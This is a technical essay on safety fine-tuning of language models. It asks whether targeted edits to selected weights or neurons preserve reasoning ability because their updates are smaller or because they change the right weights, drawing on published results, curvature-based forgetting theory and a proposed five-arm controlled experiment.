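# Does limiting update size explain why targeted safety edits preserve capabilities?

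## Targeted safety edits and the rival explanations

A large language model computes its answers from billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers then usually train the model further to decline harmful requests, a stage called safety fine-tuning. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) list three common forms in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. In supervised refusal training, the model learns to reproduce written refusals to harmful prompts. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of responses, one harmless and one harmful, and makes the harmless one relatively more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and is rewarded for the safe ones.

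All three can run as full fine-tuning, which may change every weight. A targeted safety edit instead changes only components that researchers have chosen for their link to the safety behaviour. People who build such edits commonly report that the model becomes safer and keeps more of its general ability, in mathematics or coding for example, than it would after full fine-tuning. The reason it keeps more is less clear. The edit may change the right weights. But changing only one weight in a hundred may also leave the model closer to its original state, and perhaps any equally small change would have worked as well.

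### How a targeted edit works

Most targeted edits follow one recipe: score the components, freeze all but the top scorers, then train as usual. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, spell it out for a method they call Safety Enhancement Tuning:

1. They give the model harmful prompts and collect its answers. A second model, the judge, estimates the probability that each answer is safe, and the average of these probabilities is the model's safety value S.
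2. They compute the gradient of S, meaning the rate at which S would change if each weight moved a little. Sampled words are discrete and have no gradient, so they substitute a smooth approximation of them.
3. Each weight θᵢ receives the score |σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|. The factor σ(θᵢ) is a standard deviation computed from the existing weights, and it serves as a guess at how far fine-tuning would move that weight.
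4. A mask leaves the top 1% of weights trainable and freezes the other 99%.
5. Training proceeds for 100 iterations on safe responses, with the ordinary loss for predicting the next word.

Nothing in the last step is special to safety edits. All the targeting happens in the mask.

Other methods select a different unit to edit or score it differently. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) select neurons, which they define as single rows or columns of a weight matrix. They switch off a neuron and measure how much the model's internal representation shifts. If the shift passes a threshold on every harmful query in their set, they count the neuron as a safety neuron. Their method, SN-Tune, then trains only the safety neurons on refusals by setting the gradients of all other neurons to zero. *NeuroBreak* (2025)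 uses the same procedure and calls it "targeted safety fine-tuning". *NeST* (2026) freezes the original weights, trains separate updates shared by groups of safety neurons, and then merges the updates into the weights.

These scores measure only how much a component matters for safety, and a weight that matters for refusing could easily matter for arithmetic too. Zhao and colleagues account for this in a variant of their method that skips any safety neuron that is also important on ordinary Wikipedia text.

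### The safety tax

Targeted edits are supposed to avoid a loss called the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)), where J is the model's average score on reasoning tasks, and θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after safety training. The tax is zero if the average score stays the same or improves.

The name comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiment that much of the later work builds on. Huang and colleagues took three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. All three have 32 billion weights and descend from Qwen-32B-instruct. They fully fine-tuned each model on 1,000 safety examples, with five passes through the examples and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ (the learning rate scales each training step).

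They did this with two datasets. They assembled the first, DirectRefusal, in which every example has the same one-line chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The second is a sample of SafeChain, in which a long and varied chain of thought precedes the refusal. To measure safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and calculated the share that led to a harmful answer. The table shows that share beside accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

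| Model | Safety data | GPQA accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | none | 58.59 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 35.35 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 51.52 | 30.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | none | 55.56 | 50.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DirectRefusal | 40.40 | 6.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SafeChain | 54.55 | 42.10 |
| LIMO-32B | none | 49.49 | 29.50 |
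| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 34.85 | 1.20 |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 41.41 | 30.50 |

The tests of s1.1-32B also included two sets of mathematics problems. Its average across all three benchmarks fell from 63.40 to 32.49 after DirectRefusal. The parent model, which had no reasoning training, scored 40.76, so training on a thousand short refusals more than erased the gain from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average much less, to 56.31, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful prompts.

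The LIMO-32B rows in the table show that a model can lose reasoning ability without becoming safer. With SafeChain, the model's GPQA score fell eight points and its share of harmful answers rose slightly.

The wording of the refusals also matters. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, and average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8 to 18.5. They then had the model rephrase the refusal data and trained a fresh copy on the rephrased version with the same settings. That copy's average reasoning accuracy was 48.7, and its average safety score was 96.3, compared with 99.5 for the original data. Every weight was trainable in both runs, so the number of trainable weights cannot explain the 30-point gap in accuracy.

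Huang and colleagues used only full fine-tuning and did not measure how far the weights moved, so their experiment establishes a loss of capability but not its cause.

### Measuring an update

The update is the weights after training minus the weights before it, written Δθ for the whole model and ΔW for a single weight matrix. Its size, also called the distance moved, is by default its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a matrix, this is called the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm is instead the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch any input vector.

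A small example shows how the Frobenius and spectral norms differ. Let ΔW have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). Its Frobenius norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The unit input it stretches most is (0, 1), which becomes (0, 4), so its spectral norm is 4. If we move the 4 one place to the left, the rows become (3, 0) and (4, 0), and the Frobenius norm is still 5. But the spectral norm rises to 5, because the update now concentrates all its effect on a single input direction, turning (1, 0) into (3, 4), a vector of length 5.

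Neither norm counts how many weights changed. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights and training moves each of them by 0.001. The L2 norm of the update is √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1. If training instead moves only 100 of the weights, but each by ten times as much, the norm is √(100 × 0.01²), which is also 0.1. An edit to 1% of the weights can therefore be as large as an edit to all of them. Even if those 100 weights move only 0.001 each, as they would under full fine-tuning, the norm is 0.01, which is a tenth of the full update's norm, not a hundredth. Knowing that two edits change the same number of weights also doesn't tell us how far a real optimizer moves those weights.

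In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), too, the number of trained parameters doesn't determine the size of the update. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and trains an addition to it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, write the result as W′ = W + (α/r)BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and r = 1, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Even so, adding BA generally changes almost every entry of W, and doubling B doubles the size of the update. LoRA restricts the update's rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which it can act, rather than its size. Ordinary LoRA is also not a targeted edit in the strict sense, because nobody chooses those directions for their link to safety.

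Two more terms describe how an update changes the model's behaviour. Forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one, and Mou and colleagues treat the safety tax as a case of it. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, it compares the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next word, for each prompt, before and after training. It is zero if those probabilities haven't changed. If two words were equally likely before and now have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the divergence of the old distribution from the new one is about 0.51. A model's weights can change a lot with little KL divergence on a given set of prompts if the changes barely affect its answers to them.

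### Four explanations

**The edit is smaller.** The mask may preserve capabilities only because it shortens the update. If this explanation is right, full fine-tuning, training randomly chosen weights and training the selected weights should all reduce capabilities equally when their updates have the same length, and lengthening a targeted edit should bring back the capability loss.

Published targeted edits rarely separate the effect of targeting from the effect of small updates, because their designers also keep training short. Zhao and colleagues say they want SN-Tune to minimize changes to the existing weights, and they train on 50 documents, once, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Huang and colleagues train on a hundred times as many examples, counting repeats, at fifty times the learning rate. SN-Tune's good results could therefore be due as much to short training at a low learning rate as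 to the choice of neurons.

When Zhao and colleagues trained the same few neurons of Llama2-7B-Base for ten passes, its score for general ability fell to zero, which seems to support the update-size explanation. Their other runs fit that explanation less well. Three passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ left a score of only 6.8, against about 30 for the untouched model. If the distance the weights move grows roughly with learning rate times passes, that run moved them about a third as far as the successful one-pass run but did far more damage. They did not measure this distance, so the estimate may be wrong.

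Another explanation is that targeted edits preserve capabilities because of which weights they change. Qi and colleagues explicitly argue that confining the update to safety-critical weights spares the weights that general tasks need. If so, editing the selected weights should preserve capabilities better than editing the same number of randomly chosen weights, when both updates are the same size and achieve the same safety. This requires little overlap between the weights that matter for safety and those that matter for reasoning, which selecting weights by a safety score alone does not guarantee.

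The location and size of an update can also work together. Qi and colleagues' score favours weights where a small change improves safety a lot, so a good mask may be why a short update is enough. Both camps would then be partly right, because the mask would explain why the update is short and the shortness would explain why reasoning survives.

**The edit points in a better direction.** A mask determines which weights can change, but not the direction of the change. If reasoning depended only on the sum of two weights, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would leave it intact, while raising both by 1 would disturb it, even though both updates change the same weights and have the same length, √2. If direction matters most, turning an update away from the directions that reasoning depends on should reduce the capability loss even when the mask, the update's length and the safety gain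 stay fixed.

Sun and colleagues find that the harm a small safety-training step does to reasoning depends mainly on whether the safety gradient and the reasoning gradient conflict. Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a related conjecture that full fine-tuning harms reasoning by making needless changes in many directions. Explanations based on where an update is made or on its direction both count as targeting explanations, since either factor could protect a model's abilities for an update of any given size.

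**The targeted edit may teach the model less safety.** A model that has barely changed keeps its harmful behavior along with its capabilities. If this is the whole explanation, the targeted edit's advantage over full fine-tuning should disappear once both methods reach the same attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Stopping full fine-tuning early, at the safety level of the targeted edit, should then preserve just as much reasoning ability.

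Xie and colleagues report an extreme case. They trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision. The average safety score stayed at 38.3, so the stable average reasoning accuracy (57.8 before training, 58.0 after) is not evidence that the model became safer without losing reasoning ability.

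## What theory says about small updates

Let L be a model's loss on general tasks, for instance its average error in predicting the next word of correct mathematics solutions. Safety training moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δθ. If the update is small, calculus gives an estimate of how much L rises:

L(θ₀ + Δθ) − L(θ₀) ≈ g·Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

The vector g is the gradient of L at θ₀, so g·Δθ is how much L would rise if it were linear. The Hessian matrix H contains the second derivatives of L, which describe how the slope changes as the weights move. Along any single direction, a step of length s raises L by about slope × s + ½ × curvature × s². The error grows with the cube of the step length, so the formula is reliable only near θ₀.

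Work on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, usually drops the gradient term. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues assume that training on the old task has converged to a minimum, where g is about zero. In *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026), Shu, Mu and Dai allow a small leftover gradient. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, because it wasn't trained to a minimum of the loss on mathematics in particular. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) shows that leaving out the gradient term makes the estimate of forgetting inaccurate when a network has learned the old task poorly.

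The gradient term also dominates for very short steps. With a slope of 1 and a curvature of 100, a step of 0.001 raises the loss by 0.001 through the slope and only 0.00005 through the curvature. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding about conflicting gradients. If the slope along the update is negative, the update improves general ability.

### What a size limit bounds

If the slope is zero, a step of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. A step of 1 along a direction with curvature 0.01 raises it by ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005, a hundredth as much, even though the step is ten times as long.

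Size still matters, because halving a step in any given direction cuts the rise in loss to a quarter. A size limit also caps the worst case. For a converged model, Mirzadeh and colleagues show that the loss rises by at most ½ λ_max ‖Δθ‖², where λ_max is the largest curvature in any direction. In the example, limiting the step length to 0.1 guarantees that the loss rises by at most 0.5. But a step of that length along the flat direction would raise it by only 0.00005, so we can't predict the actual rise from the limit alone.

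The curvature at the starting point can greatly affect how much a network forgets. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of image tasks. When they dropped the settings that favour flat minima for only the first task, average forgetting rose from 1.61 to 12.45. Changing only the second task's settings raised it from 1.61 to 4.77. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same bound to language models tuned on safety and capability tasks, and suggests that high curvature after safety tuning may explain why models forget safety so easily.

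Real updates can come closer to the worst case than Mirzadeh and colleagues expected. They treated the update as a random vector relative to the old task's curvature, and in a space with millions of dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular sharp direction. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the alignment in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* and found that nearly 10% of the update, by squared length, lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions. This held even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

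They write the damage to a converged model as a product:

damage ≈ ½ × α × ‖Δθ‖² × average curvature

α is the ratio of the curvature along the update to the average curvature over all directions, so it is about 1 for a random update. In the experiments, alignment between the update and the old task's high-curvature directions multiplied forgetting by a factor on the order of 1,000. The proposed explanation is that trained weight matrices have low rank, which confines the new task's gradients and the old task's high-curvature directions to the same small subspace.

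The formula makes the two main explanations of targeted edits precise. The size explanation is that targeted and full updates have about the same α, and the targeted ones do less damage because ‖Δθ‖² is smaller. The targeting explanation is that α itself is smaller for targeted updates. Because this factor can reach 1,000, α could have a large effect, but Peng and colleagues' networks were far smaller than a modern language model, and none had learned to refuse requests.

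Shu and colleagues compare two kinds of update at equal size on paper. Ordinary training follows the gradient. Zeroth-order training estimates it by nudging the weights in q random directions and seeing how the loss responds, which scatters the update. They scale the scattered update so that its expected squared length equals that of the ordinary step. If λ is the curvature of the old loss along the gradient and λ̄ is the average curvature, the scattered update meets an expected curvature of

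(1 − τ)λ + τλ̄, where τ = d/(q + d + 1) and d is the number of weights.

With a million weights and ten random directions, τ is almost 1. If λ is 100 and λ̄ is 0.01, the expected curvature drops from 100 to about 0.011, and forgetting drops with it. But if the gradient points in an unusually flat direction, scattering the update makes forgetting worse.

The scattered update also makes less progress on the new task than an ordinary step of the same size. Its average component along the gradient is multiplied by √(q/(q + d + 1)), here about 0.003, so its expected first-order progress is about 0.3% of the ordinary step's. Shu and colleagues acknowledge this shrinkage and call for controls that use a scaled-down ordinary step.

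### Why training tends to stay close

A large model can usually fit a small set of refusals in many ways, some near its starting weights and some far away. Training tends to favour certain solutions even when the loss does not explicitly favour them, which is called implicit regularization. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a hidden penalty, meaning that training behaves as if the loss had an extra term.

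For a linear model with squared error, we can identify the preferred solution exactly. Suppose the output on input x is θ·x.

1. The gradient of the squared error on each example is a multiple of that example's input vector, so every step of gradient descent is a weighted sum of training inputs. The total update Δ is therefore such a sum too.
2. Take any other update that fits the data equally well and call it Δ + n. Both produce the same outputs on the training inputs, so n changes none of them, which means that n is perpendicular to every training input.
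3. Since Δ is a sum of those inputs, n is perpendicular to Δ as well. By Pythagoras, ‖Δ + n‖² = ‖Δ‖² + ‖n‖², which is larger than ‖Δ‖² unless n is zero.

So gradient descent, run until it fits the data, ends at the solution nearest to where it started. If the output is 3w₁ + 4w₂ and has to rise by 5, gradient descent changes the weights by (0.6, 0.8), a distance of 1. Changing them by (3, −1) would also work, but the distance is 3.16. (For reinforcement learning, the analogous claim is about closeness in KL divergence.)

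Language models are nonlinear in their weights but may behave almost linearly when the weights move only a short distance. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) studies when this happens. The paper adds an explicit penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where λ now stands for the strength of the penalty, and proves that the distance from θ₀ after training time t is at most a constant times (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. This bound levels off over time, whereas without the penalty it grows in proportion to t. A strong enough penalty keeps the model inside a region where the paper can bound its deviation from a linear approximation.

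The proofs assume squared error and gradient descent, but the experiments train LoRA on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, with the usual language-model loss and the AdamW optimizer. The table shows how far the trained parameters moved and the model's accuracy at judging sentiment (SST-2) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

| Penalty λ | SST-2 distance | SST-2 accuracy (%) | CoLA distance | CoLA accuracy (%) |
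|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 91.6 | 0.960 | 79.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 93.0 | 0.695 | 80.15 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 92.4 | 0.526 | 79.38 |
| 10 | 0.336 | 91.2 | 0.350 | 79.57 |
| 50 | 0.292 | 89.3 | 0.280 | 74.59 |

On SST-2, training without a penalty moved the parameters about six times as far as training with λ = 2 and gave slightly lower accuracy. So ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably find the nearest adequate solution, and much of the distance it covers may be unnecessary. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested only the task they were training, so it is unknown whether the extra distance damaged other abilities.

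Fine-tuning can also favour solutions that are close to the pretrained model by a measure other than L2 norm. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient of a linear function is built from products of weights. Depending on the scale of the initial weights, fine-tuning prefers either many small changes to the coefficients or a few large ones. In the paper's formula, the implicit penalty on changing a coefficient is also lower if pretraining made that coefficient large. Fine-tuning then tends to reuse the features that pretraining relied on, which may not help keep those features unchanged. However, the paper's setup resets the output layer before fine-tuning, which safety training does not do.

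### Fewer weights cannot shorten the shortest update

If full fine-tuning tends toward the nearest solution, a mask that freezes some weights cannot bring the model to an even nearer one with the same fit. The masked updates that reach a given level of safety are a subset of all the updates that reach it, so the shortest masked update can't be shorter than the shortest update overall. This holds for any model, any measure of fit and any norm. It also applies to LoRA, since low-rank updates are a subset of all updates.

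Changing fewer weights can require a much larger update. Suppose a safety score has to rise by 1, and each of 100 weights raises it by 1 for every unit the weight moves. If we change all 100, we move each by 0.01, and the update's length is √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. If we change only one, we have to move it by 1, so the targeted update is ten times as long.

If one weight instead raises the score by 10 per unit and each of the other 99 raises it by 0.1, the shortest update that raises the score by 1 using all the weights has length 1/√(10² + 99 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.0995. Changing only the dominant weight requires an update of length 0.1, which is almost the same.

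The cases differ in κ, the share of the safety gradient's length that remains after masking. In a linear model, the shortest masked update is 1/κ times as long as the shortest unmasked one. κ is 0.1 when the mask keeps one of the 100 equal weights and about 0.995 when it keeps the dominant weight.

In the local expansion, if the model has no slope in L, damage is proportional to curvature times squared length. At equal safety, the masked update therefore does less damage only if the curvature along it is less than κ² times the curvature along the full update. The less of the safety gradient the mask captures, the flatter its direction must be. If the mask selects one of 100 equal weights, the curvature along its update must be less than a hundredth of the curvature along the full update, but if it selects a dominant weight, a curvature 1% lower is enough.

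Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained randomly chosen weights in the attention layers of language models with up to 13 billion weights and froze everything else. When they trained fewer weights, those weights ended farther from their starting point. The models could still fit the tasks well. In the largest model, training 0.001% of the weights gave an average score of 75.15, against 75.82 for full fine-tuning.

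### Why targeted edits may still move less

The subset argument concerns the shortest possible update, which optimizers don't necessarily find. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size, so each step changes every trained weight by roughly the same amount, set by the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small.

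At the same learning rate and for the same number of steps, training 1% of the weights should therefore move the model about a tenth as far as training all of them, as in the earlier example with 10,000 weights. This is only an approximation. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth and ends up near where it started, while a mask that selects weights with strong, consistent gradients may select the ones that move farthest. Still, the approximation gives a reason to expect targeted edits to be shorter in practice, even though the shortest possible targeted edit is never shorter than the shortest possible edit to all the weights.

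An edit that moves the weights a shorter distance may also have learned less. In the example with 100 equal weights, an idealized Adam moves every trained weight by exactly 0.001 per step. After ten steps, full training has moved each weight by 0.01 and reached the target score of 1, at a distance of 0.1. The single-weight edit has moved a tenth as far, but its safety score has risen by only 0.01. To reach the target, it needs 1,000 steps, or ten steps at a learning rate a hundred times higher, and it moves a distance of 1. In real models, Xu and Zhang found that learning rates suited to full fine-tuning left sparse masks underfitted, and that the best rate for the sparsest masks was as high as 0.1.

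When one weight dominates, the same idealized optimizer gives the opposite result, with targeted training reaching the same safety score as full training but moving only a fifth as far. Full training raises the score by 0.0199 per step, about half of it from the 99 weak weights, and reaches the target after about 50 steps. By then all 100 weights have moved by about 0.05, for a distance of about 0.5. Training the dominant weight alone takes 100 steps and moves it 0.1.

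This doesn't contradict the subset argument, because full training with Adam moved weights that barely help, and its update was five times as long as the shortest one (0.0995). It shows one way location and size could work together, because a good mask shortens the update by keeping the optimizer from moving such weights. A penalty on distance might provide much of the same benefit with every weight trainable.

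Early stopping also makes updates smaller. Rudoler and colleagues confirm empirically that stopping gradient descent early acts like a quadratic penalty on the weights. In fine-tuning, which starts from θ₀, the corresponding penalty pulls the weights back toward θ₀. But a run that stops early usually fits its data less completely, which requires a smaller update. The mask, the optimizer, the stopping point and a weaker safety result can therefore all contribute to a targeted edit's small size.

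### Spillover from small updates

If an update must move some distance to fit its examples, changes to the model's other answers may be unavoidable. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a version of this in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some evaluation population, such as mathematics questions that safety training was not meant to affect.

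The theorem depends on a quantity called tangent-space overlap, written γ. For each input, the model's output has a gradient, which lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The gradients for the fine-tuning examples span the fine-tuning tangent space, and gradient descent moves the weights mainly within this space. γ² is the smallest average squared change in the outputs on the evaluation population that a step of length 1 in this space can cause, under the same linear approximation. If γ is above zero, a step in any direction in the space changes those outputs at least a little.

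In a linear model, the proof takes three steps.

1. Gradient descent keeps the update Δ inside the tangent space, as in the nearest-solution argument.
2. To correct errors of total size ‖r₀‖ on the fine-tuning examples, the update must have length at least ‖r₀‖/σ, where σ is the largest change in the fine-tuning outputs that a step of length 1 can produce.
3. Each unit of squared length contributes at least γ² to the average squared change elsewhere, so spillover is at least ½(γ‖r₀‖/σ)².

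The smallest update that fits a new example is not always the one that least disrupts other outputs. Suppose a linear model with two weights is fine-tuned on the input (1, 0), whose output has to rise by 1. Gradient descent changes the weights by (1, 0), which raises the output on an evaluation input of (0.5, 5) by 0.5, a spillover of 0.125. A smaller learning rate would not reduce this, since any run that fits the example must raise the first weight by 1. The update (1, −0.1) also fits the example and leaves the evaluation output unchanged, because 0.5 × 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0. But this update is slightly longer, at 1.005 instead of 1, and gradient descent does not reach it because training on (1, 0) never changes the second weight.

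For nonlinear models, Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, up to constants. The proof assumes that the lists of sensitivities change slowly as the weights move, and that the initial errors are small enough to keep the weights in the region where this is true. It also assumes squared loss, gradient descent that runs until the model fits the examples, and far fewer fine-tuning outputs than weights.

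The last condition is a serious obstacle for language models. A model produces a score for every word in its vocabulary at every position, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, 1,000 refusals of 20 words each involve two billion outputs. Because γ describes the least disruptive direction available, adding examples can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that the result weakens as the dataset grows. For a realistic safety dataset, the guaranteed minimum may be close to zero.

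They experimented on small synthetic models: a linear model, a two-layer network, and one attention layer followed by a small network. They pretrained each model on two populations, A and B, then fine-tuned it on 8 to 100 relabeled examples from A and measured how much its outputs on B shifted (the spillover). The inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the experiments varied how many dimensions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, going from no shared dimensions to identical subspaces raised average spillover from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. Distance between the inputs did not reliably predict spillover, which could grow as B's inputs moved farther from A's.

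Awasthi and colleagues added an L2 penalty that pulled the attention model back toward its pretrained weights. The penalty substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but the spillover was still large when the overlap was large. They conclude that a small update alone cannot prevent spillover.

That conclusion is fair, but it does not show that size is irrelevant, because the guaranteed spillover in the third step of the proof grows with the squared length of the update. Spillover also counts every change in output, including improvements and changes that leave the chosen answer the same, so it is not the same as lost capability. The theorem supports targeting only if the evaluation outputs are less sensitive to the masked update than to a full update that fits the examples equally well. Awasthi and colleagues did not test this condition, since all their weights were trainable.

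### A guarantee for targeting neurons

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mask to limit which neurons are updated in models that take images as well as text. The method scores neurons by how strongly harmful requests activate them and how much they affect the next layer. It discards any neuron that also scores highly on harmless inputs and trains LoRA updates only for the neurons that remain, which changes fewer than 0.03% of the model's parameters.

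Their guarantee covers one step of gradient descent. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss, g_u the gradient of the loss on general tasks, and d the part of g_s that survives the mask. The step subtracts ηd from the weights, where η is the learning rate. Two numbers describe the mask:

- κ is the retained share of the safety gradient, ‖d‖/‖g_s‖, the same share that determined the length of the shortest masked update.
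- ρ is the interference, meaning the cosine of the angle between d and g_u, ignoring its sign. It is zero if the masked step is perpendicular to the general-task gradient.

If η is small enough, the safety loss falls by at least ½ηκ²‖g_s‖². Bounding each of the two terms in the local expansion shows that the general loss changes by at most ηρ‖g_u‖‖d‖ + ½βη²‖d‖², where β is an upper limit on the curvature of the general loss. For example, if ‖g_u‖ and ‖d‖ are both 1, η is 0.01 and β is 10, the general loss can change by up to 0.0055 when ρ = 0.5, but only 0.0005 when ρ = 0. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* takes a more direct approach by projecting the safety gradient away from directions that general abilities depend on.

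A lemma in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) shows that, among the directions a restriction allows, the projected gradient lowers the safety loss fastest. The lemma also applies to masks.

A small ρ alone does not establish good targeting, because a random mask also lowers ρ. A mask that keeps a random 1% of the entries retains, on average, about a tenth of the safety gradient's length, so κ is about 0.1. It also cuts ρ to about a tenth of its unmasked value. The step therefore improves safety less, and the first-order harm per unit of safety gained, which is proportional to ρ/κ, stays the same. A well-chosen mask should have a lower ρ/κ than a random one, since an equal ratio would mean that the mask had only made the step smaller.

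Shi and colleagues report neither κ nor ρ. Their selection rule makes a low ρ plausible because it discards neurons that are active on harmless inputs, but it selects by activity rather than by gradient. Their training also differs from the analysis. They used AdamW, which rescales the gradient so the step no longer points along d, and they trained for five passes in batches of 32. If they tuned on all 9,830 examples set aside for finding and tuning neurons, training took about 1,500 steps, and κ and ρ can change at each one. The proof also holds one of LoRA's two matrices fixed, but they trained both.

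The capability results are only an indirect check. On LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, ordinary LoRA lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual and language skills, from 47.1 to 30.0, while the targeted version raised it to 51.0. On Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary LoRA barely changed the score (66.6 before, 66.7 after), so there was no loss for the mask to prevent. Shi and colleagues also trained an equal share of randomly chosen neurons on the Qwen model, but reported only safety scores for that run. Without that run's capability scores or the values of κ and ρ, we can't tell whether the LLaVA result comes from the choice of neurons or from a smaller update.

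## What a fair comparison must hold equal

When a targeted edit leaves a model better at mathematics than full fine-tuning does, the two runs usually differ in several ways. The targeted run trained fewer weights, may have taken fewer steps, may have moved the weights less, and may have produced a less safe model. A fair comparison must remove the differences not being tested, but removing one often creates another.

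### Four controls that come apart

Parameter count is the easiest thing to hold equal. A study can train the selected 1% of weights in one run and a random 1% in another, which rules out the number of trainable weights as the cause of any difference. The two runs can still move the weights by different distances, and the layout of the trained weights also matters. When Xu and Zhang trained whole columns of a weight matrix instead of scattered weights, performance was lower and fell faster as the number of trained weights shrank. A random control for an edit to neurons should therefore use whole neurons chosen at random.

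Training two runs for the same number of steps doesn't make them move the same distance, because Adam usually moves the model less far when a mask freezes most of the weights. The masked run may also need more steps to finish learning. Xu and Zhang's sparse masks kept improving when trained for longer at a small learning rate, so a short run would have understated their performance. If the runs instead make the same number of passes through the data, the one with the larger dataset takes more steps, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out.

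A targeted edit and full fine-tuning can move the weights the same distance without making the model equally safe. In a linear model, if the targeted edit's mask keeps a tenth of the safety gradient's length, the edit can gain at most a tenth as much safety as full fine-tuning can at that distance. If we require equal safety instead, the distances will differ.

Matching update size and safety requires a cap on how far the weights can move and a rule that stops training once safety reaches a target. Full fine-tuning can make any update the targeted edit can, so it can meet both requirements whenever the targeted edit can, although the optimizer may not find a suitable update. Training a random subset of weights may be unable to reach the safety target within the cap. That failure would show that the weights chosen for the targeted edit matter for safety, but not that editing them preserves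 reasoning.

### The arms of a decisive test

Five training runs, or arms, would distinguish between most of the explanations. All five start from the same model and use the same safety data, but the learning rate is tuned separately for each.

1. The targeted edit, which moves the weights by some distance R.
2. A random subset with as many weights in each layer as the targeted edit, of similar magnitude, also moved by R.
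3. Ordinary full fine-tuning, which usually moves the weights farther than R.
4. Full fine-tuning inside a ball of radius R, meaning that every weight can change but the whole update can't be longer than R.
5. A stretched targeted edit, which changes only the selected weights but moves them as far as ordinary full fine-tuning does.

The random subset must match the targeted one in layer and weight magnitude, because early and late layers, or large and small weights, may differ in how much they affect the model's overall behavior. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) matched random neurons to safety neurons layer by layer, but tested them by copying activations between models, not by training them. *SafeEvo* (2026) trains a random subset with the same number of parameters as the targeted one.

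The table gives the loss of reasoning ability that each explanation predicts once all arms are equally safe.

| Explanation | Random subset | Ordinary full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning inside the ball | Stretched targeted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit is smaller | same as targeted | more than targeted | same as targeted | same as ordinary full |
| The edit changes the right weights | more than targeted | more than targeted | more than targeted | less than ordinary full |
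| The right weights make a short edit sufficient | cannot reach equal safety within R | more than targeted | same as targeted, if training finds a good update | same as ordinary full |
| The edit teaches less safety | same as targeted | same as targeted | same as targeted | same as ordinary full |

Full fine-tuning inside the ball is the most useful arm for separating the effect of update size from that of location, because it removes the mask but keeps the distance limit. A second check is to run ordinary full fine-tuning until it reaches the targeted edit's safety level. If the weights have moved farther than R but the model has lost no more reasoning ability than it did under the targeted edit, then update size does not explain why the targeted edit preserved that ability.

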